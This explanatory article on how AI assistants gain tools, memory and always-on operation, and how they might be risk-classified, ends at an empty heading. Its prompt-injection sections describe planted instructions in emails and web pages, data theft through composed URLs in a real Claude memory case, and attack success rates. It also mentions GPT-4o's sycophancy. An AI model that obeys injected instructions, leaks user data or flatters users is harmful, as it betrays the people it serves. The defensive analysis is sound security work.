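# How chatbot assistants gain tools, memory and continuous operation, and how they should be classified by risk

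## What a chatbot is, what an agent is, and how assistants are sorted by risk

An AI assistant is a software product that converses with its user in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. At first it could only reply to messages. By the end of 2026 it could also search the web, read a user's email, store facts about the user for months, and continue working on a task while nobody was talking to it. Governments and AI companies sort such products into risk classes, but a class chosen for a program that only converses may not be suitable once the program can also spend money.

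Every assistant is built around a language model, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. Many current models also accept images and sound, and work on the same principle. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The conversation doesn't change the numbers that make up the network, so the network keeps nothing from it.

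A conversation needs more than this, since a second message often makes sense only if you know the first. The early chat product therefore kept a transcript and sent all of it to the model every time. If s is the developer's standing instructions, u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the user's messages, and r₁ and r₂ are the replies so far, then the third reply is r₃ = M(s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃), where M is the model. If u₁ and r₁ are deleted from the transcript, the model will answer as if that exchange had never happened. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users learned in December 2022 that they would soon be able to view and rename their past conversations. This feature gave users a record of their chats, but the model still began each new chat with an empty transcript.

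A developer can change three things in this arrangement without changing the model: what goes into the input, what the software does with the output, and what triggers a call to the model. Nearly everything ChatGPT has gained since 2022 is a change to one or more of these.

A chatbot is an assistant that only replies to messages. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. Much of the difference is in the harness, the software that runs a model in a loop, supplies its instructions and memory, and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is structured text that the harness executes as an action, such as running a search or sending an email. A chatbot needs hardly any harness beyond the transcript.

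The same model can therefore power either a chatbot or an agent. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra powered the "Pro" option in ChatGPT's Chat tab, where a user types a question and waits for an answer. It also powered dots, the "always-on agents" OpenAI had introduced on 29 September. At the launch, Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, reported that a user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. The dot keeps working in the background and contacts the user when it needs a decision. Developers do sometimes train a model specifically to take actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) presented that year's agent as a new model related to its o3. But whether GPT-6 Astra counts as a chatbot or an agent depends on the product that uses it.

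Product names are a poor guide to whether something is a chatbot or an agent. OpenAI launched dots as "always-on agents", and nine weeks later its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described them as "proactive personal assistants". Even the Chat tab stopped being a pure chatbot long ago, and since 16 October 2026 its Pro option can split a task among several agents working in parallel.

### Why people drew a line between chatbots and agents

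The line between chatbots and agents is based on a view of how harm happens. A chatbot produces text, and a person reads it and decides what to do. If the text contains a wrong drug dose or a libellous letter, that person has a chance to notice before acting on it. An agent's output goes to software that executes it, so the email has been sent or the money transferred by the time anyone reads about it.

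British regulators make a similar distinction. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the authorities for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which is for discussion and does not set policy, defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". It contrasts them with assistants, a word it uses more narrowly than most companies do, for systems that respond to queries. An agent uses the information it looks up in a loop of planning and acting, and so completes tasks of several steps with little supervision. The DRCF does not treat search alone as enough to make a system an agent, because many assistants can search. The definition does not require a language model, and the paper counts some recommender systems as agents.

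The DRCF gives examples of what can go wrong when no human reads an agent's output before it acts. An agent that manages an inbox might send credentials or confidential messages to the wrong person. One that compares offers, accepts the terms and pays within moments leaves its user little chance to follow what it is doing.

The picture of a reader standing between a chatbot's text and the world is right about timing, because a check before an action can prevent harm that a later check can only help repair. But it misses at least two sources of harm. First, the text may hurt the reader. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the replies had become overly agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. Such replies can do damage without any tool running, and a reader who enjoys the flattery is badly placed to filter it out. Second, the reader may intend harm. Having a person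 review the text protects nobody if that person wants instructions for making a weapon.

Agents are hard to define because many of the actions an assistant takes still depend on a human decision. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users on paid plans can have the assistant draft an email in a chat and then send it from there. Since August, they can also ask for restaurant tables, see the available times and choose one to book. Both features were added to ordinary conversation. In July, OpenAI added a switch to its desktop app between Chat, for "quick questions and conversational help", and Work, for completing tasks from start to finish. Restaurant search was added to Chat but not to Work, so the switch does not separate talking from acting.

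It makes more sense to draw the line around single actions than around whole products. Each email or payment should be classified by whether a person saw it before it went out and had a real chance to stop it.

### What a risk classification decides

A risk classification is a rule that assigns a product to a class, which determines the duties of its maker or operator. In a low class, the only duty might be to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A higher class might require testing before release, written records or human oversight, or ban the product outright. Misclassification can leave a dangerous product without safeguards or burden a harmless one with paperwork. Assistants are especially difficult to classify because they keep changing after they are classified. For example, ChatGPT gained the ability to send email in the same batch of updates as interactive charts and a fix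 for autocorrect.

Classifications of AI products rest on one of four things, or on some mixture of them.

One way to sort assistants is by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider says the system is for. This is the main test for high-risk status under the European Union's AI Act, a law that sorts AI into tiers of risk. It works well for a product with one job, such as software that ranks job applicants, but a general assistant has many uses. In August 2026, when OpenAI let ChatGPT Work act on websites that require a login, its suggested uses included signing up for utilities, filling out passport renewal forms, checking the cost of an X-ray, and finding people who fit a job description. Another problem is that the provider writes the statement of purpose, and users may well have other intentions. For example, OpenAI describes the health feature in ChatGPT, which can read a user's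 medical records, as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Another way to classify assistants is by interface or function, meaning what the service looks like or does from the user's side. Laws on chatbots, companion apps and search engines work this way. An advantage is that an outsider can check such a criterion without seeing any code. But the interface may reveal very little about the system behind it. For example, on 28 October 2026 OpenAI began letting some American subscribers exchange text messages with their dots, which look like the oldest kind of chatbot on the phone, except that they sometimes text first.

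AI developers' own safety policies focus mainly on model capability, meaning the worst things a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers can measure this before release, and the result applies to every product that uses the model. Capability tests also address the risk from dangerous users, which the distinction between chatbots and agents misses. But they don't account for what each product lets the model do, so a model with access to a bank account gets the same result as one without it.

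That leaves the system's powers: what it can read, change and spend, how long it can run, and whose approval it needs. OpenAI's May 2026 launch note for ChatGPT's personal finance feature shows how powers differ from purpose. In it, OpenAI says that ChatGPT "cannot move money, pay bills, place trades" or file taxes, and that it cannot act as a financial adviser. The first part describes powers, and an engineer could test it by checking which actions the software permits. The part about advice is closer to a statement of purpose, because nothing technical separates explaining a portfolio from advising on it. The drawback of classifying by powers is that they vary from user to user. Two people with the same subscription can have very different assistants, depending on the accounts they have connected and the permissions they have granted.

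Some duties apply regardless of how an AI system is classified, because they depend on what a firm does with people's data and money. All four DRCF regulators hold that existing British law on matters such as data protection and consumer rights already covers agents. In DRCF's example, a single retail assistant could raise questions for all four regulators at once.

### From plugins to always-on operation

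OpenAI added features to ChatGPT one at a time over three and a half years. Most of the dates below come from its general release notes. Agent mode has its own notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), and the date dots reached Plus comes from OpenAI's announcement that day. Plus and Pro are paid plans for individuals; Team, Business, Enterprise and Edu are for organisations.

| Date | Addition | Who got it |
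|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | Plugins: links to other services | People on a waitlist; Plus in beta from 12 May 2023 |
| 13 February 2024 | Memory across conversations | A small test group; Plus from 29 April 2024, outside Europe and Korea |
| 14 January 2025 | Scheduled tasks: work at a set time | Plus, Pro and Team, in beta |
| 17 July 2025 | Agent mode: online tasks of several steps | Pro, Plus and Team; Enterprise and Edu from 8 August 2025 |
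| 25 August 2026 | Event triggers: a new email, for example, starts a task | Plus and Pro |
| 29 September 2026 | Always-on operation: dots | Pro and Business Premium, gradually; Plus worldwide from 2 December 2026 |

These are announcement dates, and most of the features took days or weeks to reach everyone entitled to them. The date for event triggers is the least clear. OpenAI had already mentioned tasks that repeat "on a schedule or trigger" when it launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, but the August note names the events: new Gmail messages, Slack messages and changes to pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. Always-on operation also had a forerunner, a feature called Pulse. From September 2025 it did research overnight and showed Pro users a set of updates once a day, until OpenAI folded it into scheduled tasks in June 2026.

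Much of this came from combining existing tools. According to its system card, agent mode joined existing research and browser-operating tools to a terminal for running code and to outside services such as Google Drive. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would do work "using its own computer", and a dot also has a cloud computer. Fidji Simo's *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* set out OpenAI's plan to move ChatGPT from a "reactive chatbot" to a "super-assistant" that remembers context and helps without waiting for a request.

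### Five configurations of one assistant

Real products change too often to serve as fixed points of comparison, so this section uses an invented assistant at five stages, A to E, with the same language model throughout. Its task, which OpenAI uses to advertise dots, is to deal with an increase in the user's internet bill.

| Configuration | What the assistant has | What happens with the bill |
|---|---|---|
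| A | Text only: the model and the current transcript | The user pastes in the bill, and the assistant explains the charges |
| B | A, plus web search | It also compares the price with other companies' current offers |
| C | B, plus memory and read access to email | On request, it finds the bill in the inbox and allows for a stored note that the user works from home |
| D | C, plus the ability to send, buy and run on a schedule, with approval | Each month it checks for a new bill, drafts a complaint or chooses a cheaper plan, and waits for the user's consent |
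| E | D, but always on, with standing permissions | It notices the increase when the bill arrives, writes to the company and switches plans within a spending limit the user set earlier |

Each stage has a rough counterpart in ChatGPT's history. The 2022 product was A. It became B in May 2023, when Plus subscribers got web browsing, though OpenAI paused browsing that summer after finding that it could display the full text of web pages in ways OpenAI did not want. It reached C in August 2025, when it gained access to Gmail and Google Calendar from an ordinary chat. Parts of D arrived separately, with purchases that the user confirms in autumn 2025 and email sent from a chat in June 2026. Dots come closest to E but do not fully reach it. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American subscribers on Plus and Pro can approve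 a dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet. A dot that waits for that approval is still at D for shopping.

A is clearly a chatbot and E an agent. For the assistants between them, the answer depends on which part of the definition matters most. B is not an agent by the DRCF's test, because it only retrieves information. But since June 2025, ChatGPT's search has been able to run several queries by itself for a hard question, which involves choosing steps towards a modest goal. D plans and prepares like an agent, but a person still decides on every action that reaches the outside world. Such in-between cases are one reason researchers prefer scales of autonomy to a yes-or-no test.

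The four bases of classification also group the five stages differently. Under model capability, A and E belong to the same class because they use the same model. They also share a class under intended purpose if the provider describes every version as a general-purpose assistant. An interface test might group A to D together as one chat window and separate only E, which starts the conversation. Only a test of powers separates B from C, where the assistant first gains access to the user's private correspondence.

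## Tools: how generated text becomes an action

An assistant in configuration A can only give advice about an appointment or a bill, because its harness has no tools. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model lists the steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. The user also has to type in what happened, because the model has no other way to receive that information.

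### The tool loop

Models usually use tools through function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, as the software developer Simon Willison reported at the time. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, divides the process into five steps. The harness sends the model a request with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The harness runs the code for that tool. It then sends a second request with the result. The model replies with a final answer or with more calls, in which case the harness runs them and sends back the results.

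Let s be the standing instructions, D the tool definitions and u the user's message. The model M first outputs c₁ = M(s, D, u). If c₁ is a tool call, the harness runs it, gets a result o₁, and requests c₂ = M(s, D, u, c₁, o₁). Each further call and its result are added to the transcript in the same way, and nothing else in the model's input changes. The loop ends when the model produces an output with no call, which the user sees as the reply.

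Suppose a user types "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday afternoon". The assistant in this invented example has four tools. Two work on the user's calendar (`find_events` and `update_event`), and two on the dental practice's booking service (`list_free_times` and `move_booking`). In OpenAI's format, the harness describes the first one like this:

```json
{"type": "function",
 "name": "find_events",
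 "description": "Search the user's calendar by keyword.",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"query": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["query"],
   "additionalProperties": false},
 "strict": true}
```

OpenAI inserts such definitions into the system message, alongside the standing instructions, in a syntax it has trained its models on. They take up room in the input, and developers pay for them like any other text. The guide suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start and letting the model search for the rest.

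The model's first output is a call:

```json
{"type": "function_call",
 "call_id": "call_1",
 "name": "find_events",
 "arguments": "{\"query\": \"dentist\"}"}
```

So far nothing has happened in the world. The harness can still refuse the call or show it to the user first. Here it searches the calendar and adds the result to the transcript:

```json
{"type": "function_call_output",
 "call_id": "call_1",
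 "output": "Dentist, Tue 8 Dec 2026, 09:00, Mill Road Dental, booking 4471"}
```

The `call_id` ties the result to its call, which matters when the model makes several calls at once. On the second pass the model calls `list_free_times` for Thursday, and the practice's service returns a single opening, 15:30. The third call changes something:

```json
{"type": "function_call",
 "call_id": "call_3",
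 "name": "move_booking",
 "arguments": "{\"booking\": \"4471\", \"new_time\": \"2026-12-10T15:30\"}"}
```

```json
{"type": "function_call_output",
 "call_id": "call_3",
 "output": "Booking 4471 moved to Thu 10 Dec 2026, 15:30"}
```

A fourth call, to `update_event`, corrects the calendar. On its fifth run since the user's single message, the model outputs an ordinary sentence telling the user about the new time, and the loop stops.

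The example can go wrong without any technical fault. If the harness had offered only the calendar tools, the model could have changed the calendar entry and reported success while the dentist still expected the patient on Tuesday. The `strict` setting ensures that the booking number is a piece of text, as the definition requires, but it may be the number of somebody else's appointment. OpenAI's guide advises developers to use code to fill in values that are already available. Here, the harness could copy the booking number straight from the calendar so that the model couldn't get it wrong.

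In a newer variant, the model writes a short program that makes many tool calls and returns a condensed result. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls instead when the model needs to judge each result or when the work requires approval.

Willison now defines agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". By that definition, the dentist assistant is an agent for the few seconds it takes to rebook, even though its user sees only one question and one answer.

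### The main kinds of tool

Search tools take a query or a web address and return text. They carry some risk because requesting a web page also sends out its address, which the site's owner can read.

Code execution tools run programs that the model writes. One such tool can replace many others, because a program can do anything its machine permits. In ChatGPT Work, the machine is a virtual computer in the cloud. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) examined this computer from the outside and found that Pro accounts got 8 processors and 20 GB of memory. The agent could install software, write scripts and keep databases on it.

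Plugins connect the assistant to services such as Gmail or Slack. OpenAI introduced its first plugins in 2023, then tried "Actions", connectors and apps in turn, and in July 2026 it repackaged the apps as plugins. By August the directory held more than 1,000 plugins. Most of the apps in these plugins offer separate operations, such as searching messages or sending an email, so a harness can permit one and block the other.

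Browser tools let the model operate web pages designed for people. ChatGPT Work controls a separately hosted Chrome browser through calls that click, type, scroll and take screenshots. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent pauses while the user signs in to a site, and the password goes directly to the cloud browser without passing through the model. But the login persists across tasks, as Shlok found after signing in to Google. Computer use applies the same method to the desktop, where the assistant can click through the user's own programs and move files.

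The harness can infer much less about an action's effect from a click than from a plugin call. The name `move_booking` describes what the call does, while a click on the same spot of a screen might enlarge a photo or complete a purchase. A simple rule can block a plugin's "send" operation, but to block the equivalent click, the harness has to interpret the page.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

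Function calling covers the exchange between the model and the harness, but not how the harness reaches the dentist's booking system. If every assistant needed its own code for every service, ten assistants and a hundred services would require a thousand connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives assistants and services a common format that each needs to implement only once.

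The service runs an MCP server, and the assistant's harness acts as the client. A `tools/list` request returns the names, descriptions and input formats of the server's tools, which the harness can pass on to the model. A `tools/call` request runs one of the tools. In the dentist example, the harness would translate the model's structured call into another piece of structured text, containing the method `tools/call`, the name `move_booking`, and the same booking number and time.

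The 28 July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions. Each request now contains everything the server needs to interpret it, much as each call to a language model contains the whole transcript. A server that has to store something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, can issue a reference number for the model to include in its next call. The new version also has a standard way for a server to stop partway through a call and request more input. The harness gets an answer from the user and repeats the original call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to ask users before a query deletes their data. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month.

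MCP doesn't require the harness to show a call to anyone before running it, and it can't guarantee that a tool works as described.

### Tools that read and tools that change something

`find_events` leaves the calendar as it was, and `move_booking` gives up a slot that another patient may take a minute later. MCP lets a server label its tools accordingly, with four yes-or-no hints. The project's March post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives the values that a client should assume if a server provides none:

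| Hint | What it tells the harness | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something, and not merely add to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

The most common use of the labels is to decide when to ask for confirmation. A harness might run read-only tools without asking and show a confirmation box before destructive ones. But the server writes the labels, so a malicious server can label a tool read-only and use it to delete the user's files. Under the specification, clients should not trust labels from servers they have no reason to trust. In practice, according to the post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. For a firm guarantee, the post recommends network controls or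 a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Some services also offer a read-only mode, which about 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server have turned on.

Sorting tools into those that read and those that write helps guard against accidents, but it is less useful against an attacker, because whatever a tool reads goes into the transcript and can influence every later call. As noted in the same post, a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

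### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone tries to redirect an assistant's actions by hiding instructions in content it will read, such as a web page, a calendar invitation or an email. The attack can work because the developer's instructions, the user's message and the results of tools all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to give some parts priority, but this only makes the right behaviour more likely. As Willison wrote in 2025, models cannot reliably weigh instructions according to their source.

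Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its own rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, and may never see the text that caused the trouble. The damage depends largely on the tools the assistant has, whereas a jailbreak can do harm without any. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls its tool layer a major point of "risk-amplification", because injected instructions can turn into real actions there.

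### The lethal trifecta and the rule of two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can read an attacker's instructions in the untrusted content, collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

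This kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and the user's files but can't send anything out may give its user a misleading answer, but it can't leak the files. If it can browse and send but holds nothing private, there is nothing to steal. If it handles private data and sends messages but reads only text from trusted people, an outsider has no way to instruct it, though it may still make mistakes of its own.

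A user can therefore create the danger by adding a tool that seems harmless. MCP makes this easy, because people combine servers from different suppliers, none of whom knows what else is connected. A single tool can also be enough. An email plugin that can read and send messages exposes the assistant to text from strangers, gives it access to the user's correspondence and lets it send that correspondence to others.

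An assistant can also be at risk before it has any tool that looks like an action. Configuration C, which can search the web, remember things and read email, has no "send" button. But if its web tool can open an address that the model has composed, the model can send data out by including it in the address. Willison described a real case in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude kept memories of its users and could open web pages, with strict rules about which addresses were allowed. The researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in the rules and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched.

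Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's observation into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. Its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

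The last property is broader than Willison's because "change state" also covers attacks that do harm without stealing anything, such as making an assistant delete a folder or cancel an appointment. Meta illustrates the choices with a hypothetical Email-Bot that manages an inbox. Its designers can remove A by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. Or they can restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft before the bot sends it.

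The dentist assistant has all three properties, since it reads the booking service's replies, sees the calendar, and changes both bookings and calendar entries. Under Meta's rule it should ask before calling `move_booking`, as configuration D would. Configuration E has standing permissions, so it would not ask. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits background processes poorly, because asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective, and it is researching whether other AI systems could supervise them instead. It also cautions that users may click through a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not address an agent's own errors.

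Counting properties is easy to automate if the tools have the right labels. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg, who marks tools red if they expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if they take critical actions. Software can then keep the agent from using red and blue tools together. This is stricter than Meta's rule because it forbids the combination even when no private data is involved. MCP's four hints do not yet fully support either scheme. None records whether a tool reads private data, though several proposals would add such labels.

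### How often injections succeed

These rules are based on the assumption that models will sometimes obey a planted instruction. The model behind ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, did so when the company tested it without the product's filters and confirmations. Using the visual browser, it ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of test cases. It resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation, and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. The o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, did slightly better on both kinds of data theft, resisting 80% and 75% of attempts.

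OpenAI noted that injections could do more damage than in its earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once. Some of its precautions correspond closely to parts of the trifecta. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, which removed one store of private data, and limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets, which restricted one route for sending data out.

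The models have since become much harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect injection, meaning attacks hidden in third-party content, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's internal test. It also includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. On 1,810 selected attacks involving coding, computer use and other tools, the estimated success rate against Astra was still 8.5%, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

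The internal failure rate of 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5% can both be correct. The internal figure is an average over single queries to the model, while Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one attack succeeds in 15 attempts at the same scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁵, or about 3.1%. The different counting methods therefore explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

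The attacks differed as well. OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist attacks. Gray Swan selected its benchmark's attacks from its own 2026 attack arenas. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold on the internal test and about threefold on Gray Swan's. One would expect this gap if Astra had learned to resist GPT-Red better than other attackers, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't prove that it did.

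Gray Swan's figure is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to connect an inbox, because an attacker can send fifteen emails as easily as one. Every item in both tests is an attack, so neither figure measures an ordinary user's chance of being harmed. Willison argues that even blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the 1% that work.

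Anthropic has reported an even better result for a complete product, its programming agent Claude Code. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 injection scenarios against Claude Code in "auto mode", where software decides whether an action may proceed. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Even if all the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any automated check of this kind could catch a malicious software package presented as an ordinary installation step. He concluded that it was still worth keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

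### ChatGPT Work and its defences

ChatGPT Work combines plugins, a browser and a cloud computer, and on the desktop it can also use local files and programs. It runs on the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) noted that tasks in the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says Work can stay with a project for hours. An agent that runs longer reads more pages and messages, so it has more chances to encounter a planted instruction.

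At the end of August, Willison (2026) published *Understanding ChatGPT Work*. According to a summary by news.baeke.info (2026), he found that Work combines all three parts of the trifecta. When he asked Work to describe its tools, it listed 223, six of them from his own plugins. He complained that OpenAI had not explained how Work defends against prompt injections, and guessed that it used the same "auto-review" as Codex.

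OpenAI's launch post mentions auto-review in a passage about controls for organisations. A second model checks important actions involving connected tools before they happen, to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that in OpenAI's test, auto-review blocked 100% of attempts to extract protected data, including attacks absent from the reviewing model's training. The test covered only data theft, so it does not show how well the reviewer would catch an injected instruction to delete a file or cancel a booking.

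OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a defence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injected text can still enter the transcript and distort the answer, but it has fewer ways to send data out. Willison welcomed the feature because its rules are fixed and can't be changed by clever wording. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, who would accept some loss of functionality in return.

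## Memory: what an assistant carries from one conversation to the next

After the dentist assistant moves the appointment, the details of the job are in its transcript, and the next conversation starts without them. Configuration C, however, can take into account months later that its user works from home. It can do so because software saved that fact and put it back into the model's input, while the network stayed the same.

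This takes two steps that a plain chatbot lacks. After a user's nth conversation, with transcript Tₙ, the software updates its store of notes to Kₙ = W(Kₙ₋₁, Tₙ), where W is its method for writing and revising notes. When the user later sends a message u, the software selects some of the notes, m = R(Kₙ, u), and the model replies with r = M(s, m, u), where s is the standing instructions as before. M is the same for every user, so K holds everything personal.

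*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of when models should disregard old memories, observes that assistants increasingly use a simple design that inserts text about the user directly into the system context of later conversations. This puts that text alongside the developer's instructions.

### Writing, consolidation, retrieval and deletion

An assistant can write to its memory by calling a tool. ChatGPT saved memories with a tool named `bio`, which it could call at the user's request or because a detail looked useful. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happened, using ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users had obtained under European data protection law and donated. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories. Of these, 84, or 4%, followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "note that", and ChatGPT saved the other 96% without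 one. A search for set phrases will miss some requests, but probably too few to change the finding that most memories were saved unasked. The memories were mostly faithful, with 84% directly grounded in what the user had said.

Consolidation means merging, rewriting and dropping accumulated notes. Without it, a store fills with outdated entries. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose memories included both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". But each rewrite can lose information. One summary might shorten "usually works from home" to "works from home", and a later one might turn that into "needs fast internet at home all day". Neither change looks like a mistake, yet the assistant may now recommend a more expensive internet plan than the user needs. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this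 semantic drift and suggests measuring it by comparing the current note with a preserved original.

Retrieval is the selection of which notes the model sees. A short profile can be included in full in every conversation, while a long history needs a search. According to its *Memory overview*, the open-source assistant OpenClaw loads its main memory files when a session starts and lets the model search older notes by meaning as well as by exact words. The search can miss a relevant note or return one that resembles the question but concerns something else. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show every factor.

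Deleting a fact from an assistant's memory is hard because the fact can be stored in several places. To make ChatGPT forget that they work from home, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it. They also have to remove the fact from the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting only the chat can leave the saved memory in place. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention the fact less often but doesn't erase the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

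### Three designs

| | Saved list (ChatGPT, 2024) | Background synthesis (ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026) | Editable files (OpenClaw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the software writes | During a conversation | In the background, from many past chats | During a conversation, plus scheduled consolidation |
| Form of the store | Separate short entries | A profile that changes over time | Text files in the assistant's workspace |
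| How an old note gets updated | The user corrects or deletes it | The software rewrites it | The user or the assistant edits the file, or consolidation replaces the note |
| What the user can inspect | Every entry | A summary that may omit details | The files themselves |

The saved list was easy to understand. Users could open it, read each entry and remove what they didn't want. But it captured little, and its entries went out of date. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post on its new memory system, compared the old one to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

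"Dreaming" is OpenAI's name for background synthesis, in which a process running outside the conversation goes through the user's chat history and produces an updated account of what matters. The first version, in April 2025, supplemented the saved list. The third, which OpenAI began releasing in June 2026, can serve as the main memory system by itself. It also revises notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users have less upkeep to do, but they also know less exactly what is stored, because the summary page doesn't show everything ChatGPT can draw on. They can switch back to the list where that option is available.

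OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, with "no hidden state" according to its documentation. `USER.md` holds the user's preferences, `MEMORY.md` holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important, then replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Its own background process, also called dreaming, promotes some daily notes to `MEMORY.md`. It selects them partly by how often the assistant has retrieved them and for how many different queries.

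The files also define the assistant. According to *Agents Unleashed*, `IDENTITY.md` describes the agent and `SOUL.md` contains rules for its behaviour, and both the user and the agent can edit them. In the notation above, part of s has moved into K. Changing the store can therefore alter how the assistant is supposed to act, as well as what information it has about its user. OpenClaw's documentation cautions that memory "does not enforce policy". A note telling the assistant to ask before paying is text that the model may not follow, so a firm limit has to come from the approval settings or a sandbox.

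### What OpenAI's recall test measures

OpenAI compared three generations of ChatGPT's memory on prompts that require knowing a fact about the user. In one example, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and a good answer has to fit the camera and lights the diver mentioned in earlier chats. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the scores.

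| Version | Success at recalling facts |
|---|---|
| 2024: saved list | 41.5% |
| 2025: saved list and first version of dreaming | 67.9% |
| 2026: third version of dreaming | 82.8% |

On a test of following preferences, the score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On another test, of questions whose right answer changes with time, such as where to find dinner after a trip has ended, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

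To pass the recall test, the software must save a fact and find it again, and the model must apply it, so the test is a good measure of usefulness. ChatGPT improved a great deal on it, but the newest version still failed about one in six recall questions and one in four time-dependent questions.

But in every recall prompt, the personal fact belongs in the answer. The test doesn't measure whether ChatGPT should have saved the fact, whether it also brings the fact up where it doesn't belong, or whether someone other than the user planted it. A system that stored everything would have an advantage on such a test. The scores therefore don't show whether the memory is safe, and a better score might even come with more of the problems described below.

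### The case for memory

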